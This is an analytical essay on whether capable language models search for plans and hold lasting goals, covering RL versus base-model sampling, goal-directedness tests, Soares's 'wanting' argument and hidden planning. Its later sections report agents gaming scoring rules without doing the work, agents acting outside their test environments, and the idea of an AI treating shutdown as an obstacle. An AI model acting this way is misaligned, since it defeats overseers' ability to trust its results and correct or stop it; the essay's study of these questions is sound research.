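1. The program extends the current text by a block of 192 tokens, using the base model at a low temperature.
2. It picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
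3. It replaces the old text x with the rewritten text x′ with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]). Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The q terms correct for the fact that some texts come up as proposals more often than others.
4. After ten rounds of rewriting it moves on to the next block, and it continues until the answer is complete.

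On MATH500, this took nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered each question once. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The GRPO version was trained only on mathematics.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
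| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The sharpened sampler searches in a loose sense, because it generates alternatives, scores them by the probability of the text, and tends to keep the more probable one. But it doesn't predict what would happen if someone acted on the answer, or compare that result with a goal, so it doesn't fit U(f(a)). If the route mapper from the delivery example used this method, it would send the van to the closed bridge more consistently.

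The sampler does look ahead in one respect. Karan and Du describe an "implicit bias towards planning for future high likelihood tokens", and *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a related method that samples possible continuations before choosing each token. Both methods look ahead to further text, which helps with mathematics only to the extent that pretraining has made correct solutions more likely than wrong ones. On MATH500, low temperature alone produced 19.4 of the 25.2 points of improvement, without looking ahead.

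So far, sharpened sampling has matched reinforcement learning only on easier problems. Matching it on hard ones would be strong evidence for the critics, because neither rewards nor a checker would have contributed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. On the 2024 problems it scored 9.6%, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the reinforcement-trained model. On the 2025 problems it did about as well as always taking the most likely token. It also produced more answers that broke off or repeated themselves. On MATH-500, across three base models, it recovered only 18 to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Ordinary sampling in this paper already used a fairly low temperature, which helps explain why sharpening gained less than in the earlier study. The paper tested one configuration of the sampler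 with one length limit, so a better version might do more.

### Knowing how and knowing when

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories by the internal activity that accompanied them. Thinking models are trained to reason at length before answering. Each category stands for a kind of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that makes the base model produce that kind of step when software adds it.

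They then built hybrids of base and thinking models. A hybrid outputs the base model's next token unless the thinking model would choose a different one. In that case, the thinking model's activity determines which category comes next, and the base model writes the token with that category's direction added. On three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered on average about 76% of the gap between base models and purely reinforcement-trained ones, while steering 5 to 12% of tokens. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, for example, the base model scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the thinking model 97.2%. When the researchers replaced the directions with random ones, the hybrids they tested did worse than the base models alone.

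The hybrids recovered only about 11% of the gap for models whose training had included reasoning written by another model. Venhoff and colleagues infer that training on another model's solutions teaches new kinds of reasoning step, whereas reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use the ones it has. They acknowledge that their method may be worse at finding the right directions for models trained on another model's solutions.

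Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler version of the experiment on 120 AIME problems. Wherever the base model's most likely token differed from the reinforcement-trained model's, they used the trained model's token, which happened at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough to raise accuracy to 13.2%. But inserting "Wait" according to a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%, although the trained model often writes that word before checking its work.

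Both experiments show that the two models differ in surprisingly few places. Those differences could still be important, because each borrowed token changes everything the base model writes afterwards. A chess player who knows how to sacrifice a piece but not when to do it lacks much of the skill. The base model also isn't solving the problems by itself in either hybrid, because the trained model keeps running and supplies the timing. Someone who holds the default version of the necessity claim could reply that the timing is the deep pattern. Noticing that an approach has failed and going back to try another is close to what Yudkowsky meant by finding ways around obstacles.

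### Cases where reinforcement learning adds something

Several later studies agree with Yue and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found almost the same pass@256 for the base and reinforcement-trained models, 61.6% and 61.4%. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with post-training, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 samples and the trained model solved 19. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model had solved only after reinforcement learning. When allowed up to 64 samples, the base model solved all 29.

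GRPO seldom teaches a model to solve new problems because it scores each answer against the average for its group. If every answer to a problem is wrong, they all equal the average and the problem has no effect on the weights, so the model learns least from the problems that most need a new method. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got round this by first training the student model on a stronger model's solutions to a few problems at the edge of the student's ability. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. The stronger model's solutions added new information, so neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning fully explains the gain.

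Pass@256 can also fall while a model learns to solve new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more problems that it had sometimes solved were no longer solved. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model currently failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Some of the newly solved problems may already have been within the base model's reach, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

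It is also hard to say what should count as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of a correct solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and a base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 4.5 million attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed about 21% of the time. The model can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, even though the training taught it no new kind of step.

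*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures, because the researchers controlled everything the model saw in pretraining. They pretrained a small model on chains of single rewriting steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder strings one step at a time. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the final letter. The model learned to combine steps, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", using shortcuts that were absent from its pretraining. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved no problems in 1,024 samples each, while the trained model reliably solved such problems within 16. The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B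 on a task of simplifying logic circuits.

These shortcuts combine familiar rules, and once a model has learned a shortcut, it can apply it without comparing alternatives. In Millidge's terms, the new ability is amortised. Reinforcement learning can therefore give a base model new abilities without making it search for plans.

The length of training may matter too. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study which argued that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model had not solved even with extensive sampling. ProRL used more training steps and a broader mix of tasks than usual. The negative result in *What Broke & Why* doesn't contradict it, because that test did not use the same training method.

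Results also differ for agents that use tools over many turns. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) found that the reinforcement-trained agent's lead over the base model grew as k increased, the opposite of the usual pattern in mathematics. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that reinforcement-trained agents stayed ahead as k increased. In such tasks a model has to react to the results of its earlier actions, and it gets little practice at this from text written by other people.

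Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only amplifies existing ones depends on the state of the base model. In Qu's experiments, small models that reliably performed each step still failed to learn a combination of steps if no complete solution came up in training. A modest number of worked examples was enough for them to start learning. This fits both sets of results. Reinforcement learning makes success common when the base model already succeeds occasionally. If the base model never succeeds, progress depends on easier problems, a teacher or some other source of complete solutions.

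### What pretraining can be credited with

A base model's accuracy on a single attempt is the cleanest measure of what pretraining achieves, since no checker, rewriting or reward contributes to it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model by current standards, scored 71.1% on MATH-500 and 10.0% on the AIME problems. Pretraining also accounts for the rare valid solutions to harder problems that Yue and colleagues confirmed by hand, and for many of the reasoning steps that reinforcement-trained models use.

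Pretraining alone doesn't explain the reliability of today's models on hard problems, their timing in long chains of reasoning, or most of their skill as agents. When a system succeeds by sampling many answers and testing them, part of its success is due to that search.

Even a base model's abilities may not come from text prediction alone, because pretraining text now includes solutions written by earlier models, some of which were trained with reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions lets a model solve problems that its base version could not. If the pretraining text already contains such solutions, anyone who uses the base model for comparison will attribute to text prediction some abilities that rewards originally produced. The effect of "Alright" may be a small example, since Zhang and colleagues describe the word as a cue from Qwen3's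 training data. Ngo's original example avoids this problem because GPT-3 is older than nearly all such text, but GPT-3 was also a much weaker model.

The comparisons with base models also use problems much easier than the open mathematical questions that AI systems settled in 2026. Most involve models with 32 billion weights or fewer and problems with known answers. A base model's 71% on MATH-500 is evidence against the necessity claim only if competition problems are hard and novel enough for the claim to apply.

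## Whether capable models pursue goals coherently

The argument from language models also depends on the models that solve hard problems showing little sign of coherent goals. By 2023 some critics were treating this as settled and asking when people who had expected AI systems to behave like agents would change their minds. Soares answered them that November in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He accepted that language models seemed "not very want-y", but pointed out that they were also poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with extensive foreshadowing. He called these two observations "more-or-less the same fact".

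### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Soares says an AI wants an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside it. Soares gives the example of a blender. Nobody would normally say it wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start talking about its goal. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and a chess program meets the definition in a small way because it reaches checkmate against many different defences.

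Soares links wanting to long tasks because the world is large and full of surprises. A plan for months of work will run into problems that nobody foresaw, and a system that changed targets at each one would rarely reach its original target. To succeed, it has to find a way around each problem and keep pursuing the same target. He would therefore be very surprised if systems succeeded at long tasks without more wanting.

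He separately claimed, with even less argument by his own account, that the system might not want what its developers trained it to achieve. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he pointed to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who want good meals and admiring friends and who invented birth control. An AI trained to complete tasks could similarly end up wanting a mix of things that usually accompanied completing them. If its developers then tried to shut it down, it would treat that as one more obstacle to get around. The danger depends heavily on this claim, because persistence is much less worrying in a system that pursues only what its user asked for and stops when told to.

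If Soares is right, GPT-3's lack of agency is weak evidence for Ngo, because GPT-3 couldn't do long tasks either. But this defence is narrower than the necessity claim. Soares was writing about long tasks that outside events keep disrupting, whereas a competition problem can be hard without being long, and nothing unexpected happens while the solver works on it. The difference isn't absolute, since a failed line of proof is a kind of obstacle. Still, if a model solved hard, self-contained problems with very little wanting, that wouldn't contradict Soares's claim about long tasks.

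### Prompted goals and lasting goals

Soares admitted that his point seemed almost tautological to him. If wanting an outcome means reaching it despite obstacles, then a system that reliably completes tasks full of obstacles wants, by definition, to complete them. In the comments, Christiano objected that this is not the kind of wanting involved in arguments about AI risk. A model may be very good at working out which action would produce the most X, and just as good at doing so for Y. Users can then control what it wants by changing the prompt, whereas the usual arguments depend on people being unable to control what it wants.

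Another commenter distinguished "being able to pursue goals" from "having a goal". People can pursue many goals for a while without devoting their lives to any of them. Similarly, the route searcher in the delivery example finds a route to whatever address it is given. To detect a lasting goal, we have to change the prompt and see whether the system still steers towards the same outcome.

Another commenter in the thread said they could make plans for destroying the world without wanting to do it. A defender of Soares replied that this changed the question from whether a system can do something without wanting anything to whether it can do it without wanting that particular thing. A person who makes such a plan on request does want to answer the request, probably because that serves some other goal of theirs. This makes Soares's position consistent, but it assumes that a model good at answering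 hard questions would also have some further goal, and the example of a person can't establish that.

One commenter who held the opposing view predicted that AI systems would do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness". They gave a 70% chance that, by 1 December 2025, AI could write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with a random novel from a typical American bookstore. They were 85% confident that, if AI could do this, systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could too, so the implied chance of both was about 60%. They also predicted that supporters of Soares's views would have a new defence of them by the same date.

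A reply complained that the forecast left out almost all of the disagreement, because nobody had said what "tool-like" meant or how to measure it. The forecaster suggested asking a group of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. A contest between novels could settle only the part of the forecast about writing ability, because a model might write a brilliant trilogy either because it wants to finish trilogies whenever it can or because someone asked for one.

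### How fully models use their abilities

Most attempts to measure goal pursuit since then have studied goals that the researchers put in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated how hard a model pursues such a goal from how capable it is. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score from random actions, and R* is what the model would score if it made full use of its abilities. A value of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and 0 means it does no better than random actions.

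To estimate R*, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. In one task, a model had to pick two blocks from a simulated set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. Each block was 5 to 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers used its errors in that test to simulate which two blocks it would have chosen if it had measured as carefully while building the tower.

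Two blocks chosen at random from five make a tower 15 cm high on average, and the two tallest make one 17.5 cm high. Suppose a model measures blocks accurately enough to build towers averaging 17.3 cm, but the towers it builds average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or about 0.65.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved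 the towers it built, but it still fell well short of its estimated ability.

In the task closest to Soares's definition, models had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the software interfered. Each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high, so by early 2025 some models could keep to a target despite obstacles, at least in a small world with at most five blocks. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower, although they could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, so having an ability is partly separate from using it fully.

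A low score is ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops early may be weakly pursuing a tall tower or strongly pursuing a quick finish. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that neither behaviour nor internal states can give an objective measure of goal-directedness. That doesn't seem to be enough reason to give up on such tests, because two descriptions of a model's goals can fit the same towers and still predict different behaviour when someone tells the model that time doesn't matter.

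### A model looking for a square

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They compared its moves with the best moves, calculated by a standard route-finding algorithm.

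The model made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Walls reduced accuracy more, from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on familiar layouts.

The researchers also added keys to some runs. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This looks like a mild case of what Soares described, a pull towards something that used to accompany success. The pull did not come from the instructions, but it hardly amounted to a lasting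 goal, since the model still reached the square in 98.9% of these runs.

To test whether the model made wrong moves because it pursued its goal weakly or because its internal map was inaccurate, the researchers trained small networks, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probes classified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and its goal near their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the map recovered by the probes. Many apparent lapses may therefore be sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. Some of this agreement must be due to chance, because there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good.

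The probes also predicted the model's next move 66.5% of the time after it had reasoned. Before it reasoned, they predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But the model's moves changed only when the researchers altered its activity in every layer at once, so it is unclear how the model uses the information the probes detect. Information about a coming move also doesn't show that the model compared that move with others.

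Everitt's and Arghal's tests both show models pursuing a goal given in the prompt, imperfectly but recognisably. Neither study tested whether any goal persists when the prompt changes, and in the grid tests each new map sets the goal's location.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A lasting goal that conflicts with a task should leave a pattern in a model's mistakes, because a model pursuing the wrong thing should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for this pattern by having models attempt each task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into two parts:

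error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much the results differ between attempts. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 as the mistakes become more random.

For coding tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. If a model passes one test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error shows that incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate:

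| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Qwen3 model on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also divided the attempts at each question or coding task into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though these results were quite noisy.

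The paper predicts that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will usually fail inconsistently, without serving any stable goal. Such inconsistency is evidence against a lasting wrong goal that affects everything a model does. Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample to a safety question about being disconnected, which is hard to reconcile with a firm desire to stay switched on.

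But a model can make incoherent errors and still strongly pursue the right goal, because the measure describes only its failures. In the table, the model with a 90% pass rate is the most incoherent, but it also reaches its target most reliably, so it comes closest to wanting in Soares's sense. The measure would also miss a wrong goal that influenced behaviour only in rare situations, since such a goal would have little effect on answers to a science quiz. Hägele and colleagues add that they chose tasks with well-defined right answers, and that consistent errors could come to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing.

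They also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model that generates text or takes actions is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step, and almost no possible dynamical systems act as optimisers of a fixed objective. We can't conclude much about trained models from this, because systems that write working code are also very rare, and training still produces them. Coherence depends on which systems training selects, and reinforcement learning selects for systems that reach a result.

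Another of their experiments has a similar limitation. They trained transformers of different sizes to imitate the steps of a program minimising a mathematical function. Larger models were quicker to learn where to go than to learn how to stay on course over many steps. But the models learned by copying steps and received no reward for reaching the minimum, so their training didn't teach them to notice and correct drift.

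### Task length and goal pursuit in 2026

The tasks that models can complete have become much longer since these experiments. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of expert human work, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put this horizon at about 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than 20 times as long as 110 minutes, though METR's set of tasks also changed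 in between.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Even with these reservations about measurement, nobody can still say that language models fail at long tasks, so the weakness Soares used to explain their lack of wanting has largely gone.

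Wanting, in the behaviourist sense, has very probably increased too. An agent that does a week's worth of programming has to keep returning to the same target after failed tests and wrong assumptions, at least when the task involves surprises. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* provides some direct evidence. It tested agents on small artificial tasks meant to isolate abilities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on a simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. This is close to what Soares predicted, but the results are preliminary, and newer models tend to be better at most things, which produces high correlations even between barely related abilities.

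The evidence for lasting goals is weaker. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes because the agent had met the scoring rule without properly doing the work. That fits Soares's claim that a system may pursue something other than what its developers intended. If the same agent aims for a passing score whatever its instructions, that aim doesn't come from the prompt, and it is the closest thing in these results to a goal that lasts across situations. But the agent may instead have learned tricks that earned rewards in training. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to block the familiar tricks and see whether the agent finds new ones.

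METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes agents that acted outside their test environments, in one case over several days. Such persistence makes it hard to describe capable models as passive predictors, but an agent could persist like this either to complete an assigned task or to pursue a goal that it would carry into the next task.

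On the evidence so far, the forecast in the comments was more accurate than a strong reading of Soares, because agents do long tasks and experiments have mostly found them pursuing goals that people gave them. Soares was still more accurate than the critics he was answering, because the models that do long tasks no longer look goalless. The only language models that show hardly any sign of goals are systems like GPT-3, which were much less capable, and base models working on short, self-contained problems.

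### The part played by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could explain the rise in both task length and goal pursuit, since gains have been largest where it is easiest to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that reinforcement learning drove progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Models lagged on work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

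The timing also fits. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending, because that share can't keep rising quickly for long. But developers changed many other things in those years, including the scaffolds around their models, and some commenters on Soares's post expected scaffolds to supply most of the agency.

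Hägele and colleagues state the strongest version of this view, writing that language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning and have to be trained to act like optimisers. Zhai and Shao's finding that reinforcement-trained agents keep their lead over base models in tool use also supports this view. The view would also explain why GPT-3 could reason a little without acting like an agent, since its training never rewarded it for getting a result.

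This explanation only partly conflicts with Soares's. If developers can reach week-long tasks only by rewarding results, task length and wanting will rise together, as he expected. But if they could reach the same length by training a model on worked examples, the wanting might be a side effect of rewarding results. The three main experiments can't settle which is true, because they tested models that had already been through post-training and did not compare versions with equal ability but different amounts of reinforcement learning.

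A better test would train two agents from the same base model, one on solutions written by people and the other with rewards for success, until both could complete equally long tasks. Researchers would then change the instructions partway through a task, or tell the agents to stop, and record how often each kept working towards the original goal. If the reward-trained agent did so much more often, reinforcement learning would explain at least part of the persistence. If both did so equally often, that would favour Soares's view that the persistence comes with the ability to do long tasks.

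## Whether models search internally without showing it

A model with no lasting goals could still search, as the route searcher in the delivery example does. If a language model searched inside its layers, someone who saw only its outputs would miss it, so critics need evidence about the computation itself.

### Where a search could take place

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen3-32B), which calculate numbers called activations. The model could run a search entirely within the computation for one token, such as the last one before an answer, but only a small one, because each layer runs only once per token. To score five candidates there, the model would need five copies of the weights that do the scoring.

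A search could also be spread across tokens. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, lets the model read activations stored at earlier tokens. The model could score each candidate where it appears, using the same weights every time, and compare the scores at the end. But a layer can only use what lower layers have produced, so extra tokens allow more calculations in parallel but not a longer chain of them.

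Written reasoning removes that limit. Each intermediate result the model writes down enters the bottom layer as new input, so the chain can continue for as long as the model keeps writing.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of hidden planning comes from a study at Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find improvisation, with the model starting the line in any sensible way and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end. They tested this in several steps:

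1. They trained a substitute network to reproduce the model's calculations using 30 million features, units that often respond to a single recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound.
2. They traced the word "rabbit" back to the features that had contributed to it. Some of the most important were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".
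3. They changed these features in the original model. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote lines that led to "habit" instead. When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the last word changed too, but only if they made the change at the line break.
4. They looked at the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features had helped to produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them changed that wording as well.
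5. They added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a line about moonlight, for example, "peaceful night" became "the meadow's verdant green".

The model had chosen a target before it began the line and wrote towards it. The line changed when the researchers changed the feature, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation. The experiment doesn't show how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether the model had improvised the rest or their method had missed the planning.

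Choosing a target in advance is only part of plan search. The model had two candidate words active at once and settled on one, which is a comparison of a sort. But the experiment provides no evidence that the model drafted a line for each word, predicted how each would turn out and kept the better one. The features for sound and meaning may simply have supported "rabbit" more strongly. The result resembles the goal compass in the Manhattan taxi model, which favoured turns towards the destination without comparing finished routes.

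### Look-ahead in other models

Earlier evidence was mostly less direct. Researchers had trained probes to read upcoming words from a model's activations, and a 2024 study had found learned look-ahead in a network that plays chess. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why a successful probe isn't enough to show planning. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, though the task needs no planning. They therefore set two conditions. The model's internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning. It must also shape the words in between so that the later word fits, which they call backward planning.

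In the simplest test, models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it, so a model has to predict the noun before it can reliably choose the article. Of five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always chose "a". The models were planning, but only a word or so ahead. Features for the coming noun were already active before the article, and switching them off made a correct "an" less likely. Strengthening them where a model had failed made "an" much more likely.

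In rhyming couplets, the same models mostly improvised. Near the end of the second line, features that signal the end of a line caused the model to retrieve the sound to rhyme with from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced that sound, the larger models often ended on the new rhyme, but the words before it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the Plan?*, which tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They calculated the average difference in a model's activations between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another, then added that difference at a single token at the end of the first line. In one case, this changed the next line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

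They also tested whether the earlier words in a line lead up to its rhyme. They took the second line by itself, removed the last word and had the model fill it in. Without the first line, the models had nothing to rhyme with, yet all 23 restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. Some were base models, so pretraining alone produces some planning of this kind, although instruction-tuned versions generally scored higher.

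The steering results have a simpler explanation in many of these models. Altering the activations on the last word of the first line may just make the model process that word as a different one, such as "night" instead of "wing". A model that chooses its rhyme only when it reaches the rhyming word would then switch rhymes too. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, checked this by altering the activations at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had stored its planned word. They tested three model families, with models of up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes, in up to 63% of samples. The others still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line and hardly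 used the information stored at the line break. The probes that predicted a model's next moves in the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues may also have detected information that the model hardly used.

The open models therefore look ahead, but usually not far, and none of these experiments found a model comparing several complete plans. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage planning. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is penalized only slightly, and its next prediction still follows the correct "an" from the real text. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words, so a bad start can spoil the result. If this is right, hidden planning should become more common as developers use more reinforcement learning, but the experiments did not test that.

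### How far hidden search can reach

An informal experiment posted on an online forum came closer to testing for search, because the models had to find the best of several options. Each option was a position and a short list of digits, and its value was the digit at that position, counting from zero.

| Option | Position | Digits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
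| C | 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 |

Here the answer is C. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo both did best when they could explain their reasoning before answering. When they had to reply with a single letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo had some success if the instructions came before the list, which let it work out each value as it read the option. It failed if the instructions came after the list, when it had to do everything in the last few tokens. The post tentatively concludes that strong search is more likely to appear in written reasoning than inside the network. The failure with late instructions is weak support for this, because GPT-4 Turbo was then nearly as bad at looking up a single value. It may have failed because it couldn't do the lookup, whether or not it could have compared the results.

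Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tested models on fairly easy competition problems that they had to answer immediately. Adding meaningless text, such as a row of numbers, before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from such text. The added text contains no information about the problem, so the improvement probably comes from calculations the model does at the extra tokens. A model would need the same ability to spread a hidden search across tokens.

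*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on questions that take a person roughly three minutes. The length of question that frontier models can answer at that rate has doubled about once a year since 2019. Some of the questions test recall, so three minutes of human work doesn't mean three minutes of search, but the older finding that models can do very little internally is out of date. The advantage of written reasoning has also grown, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains in ability since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

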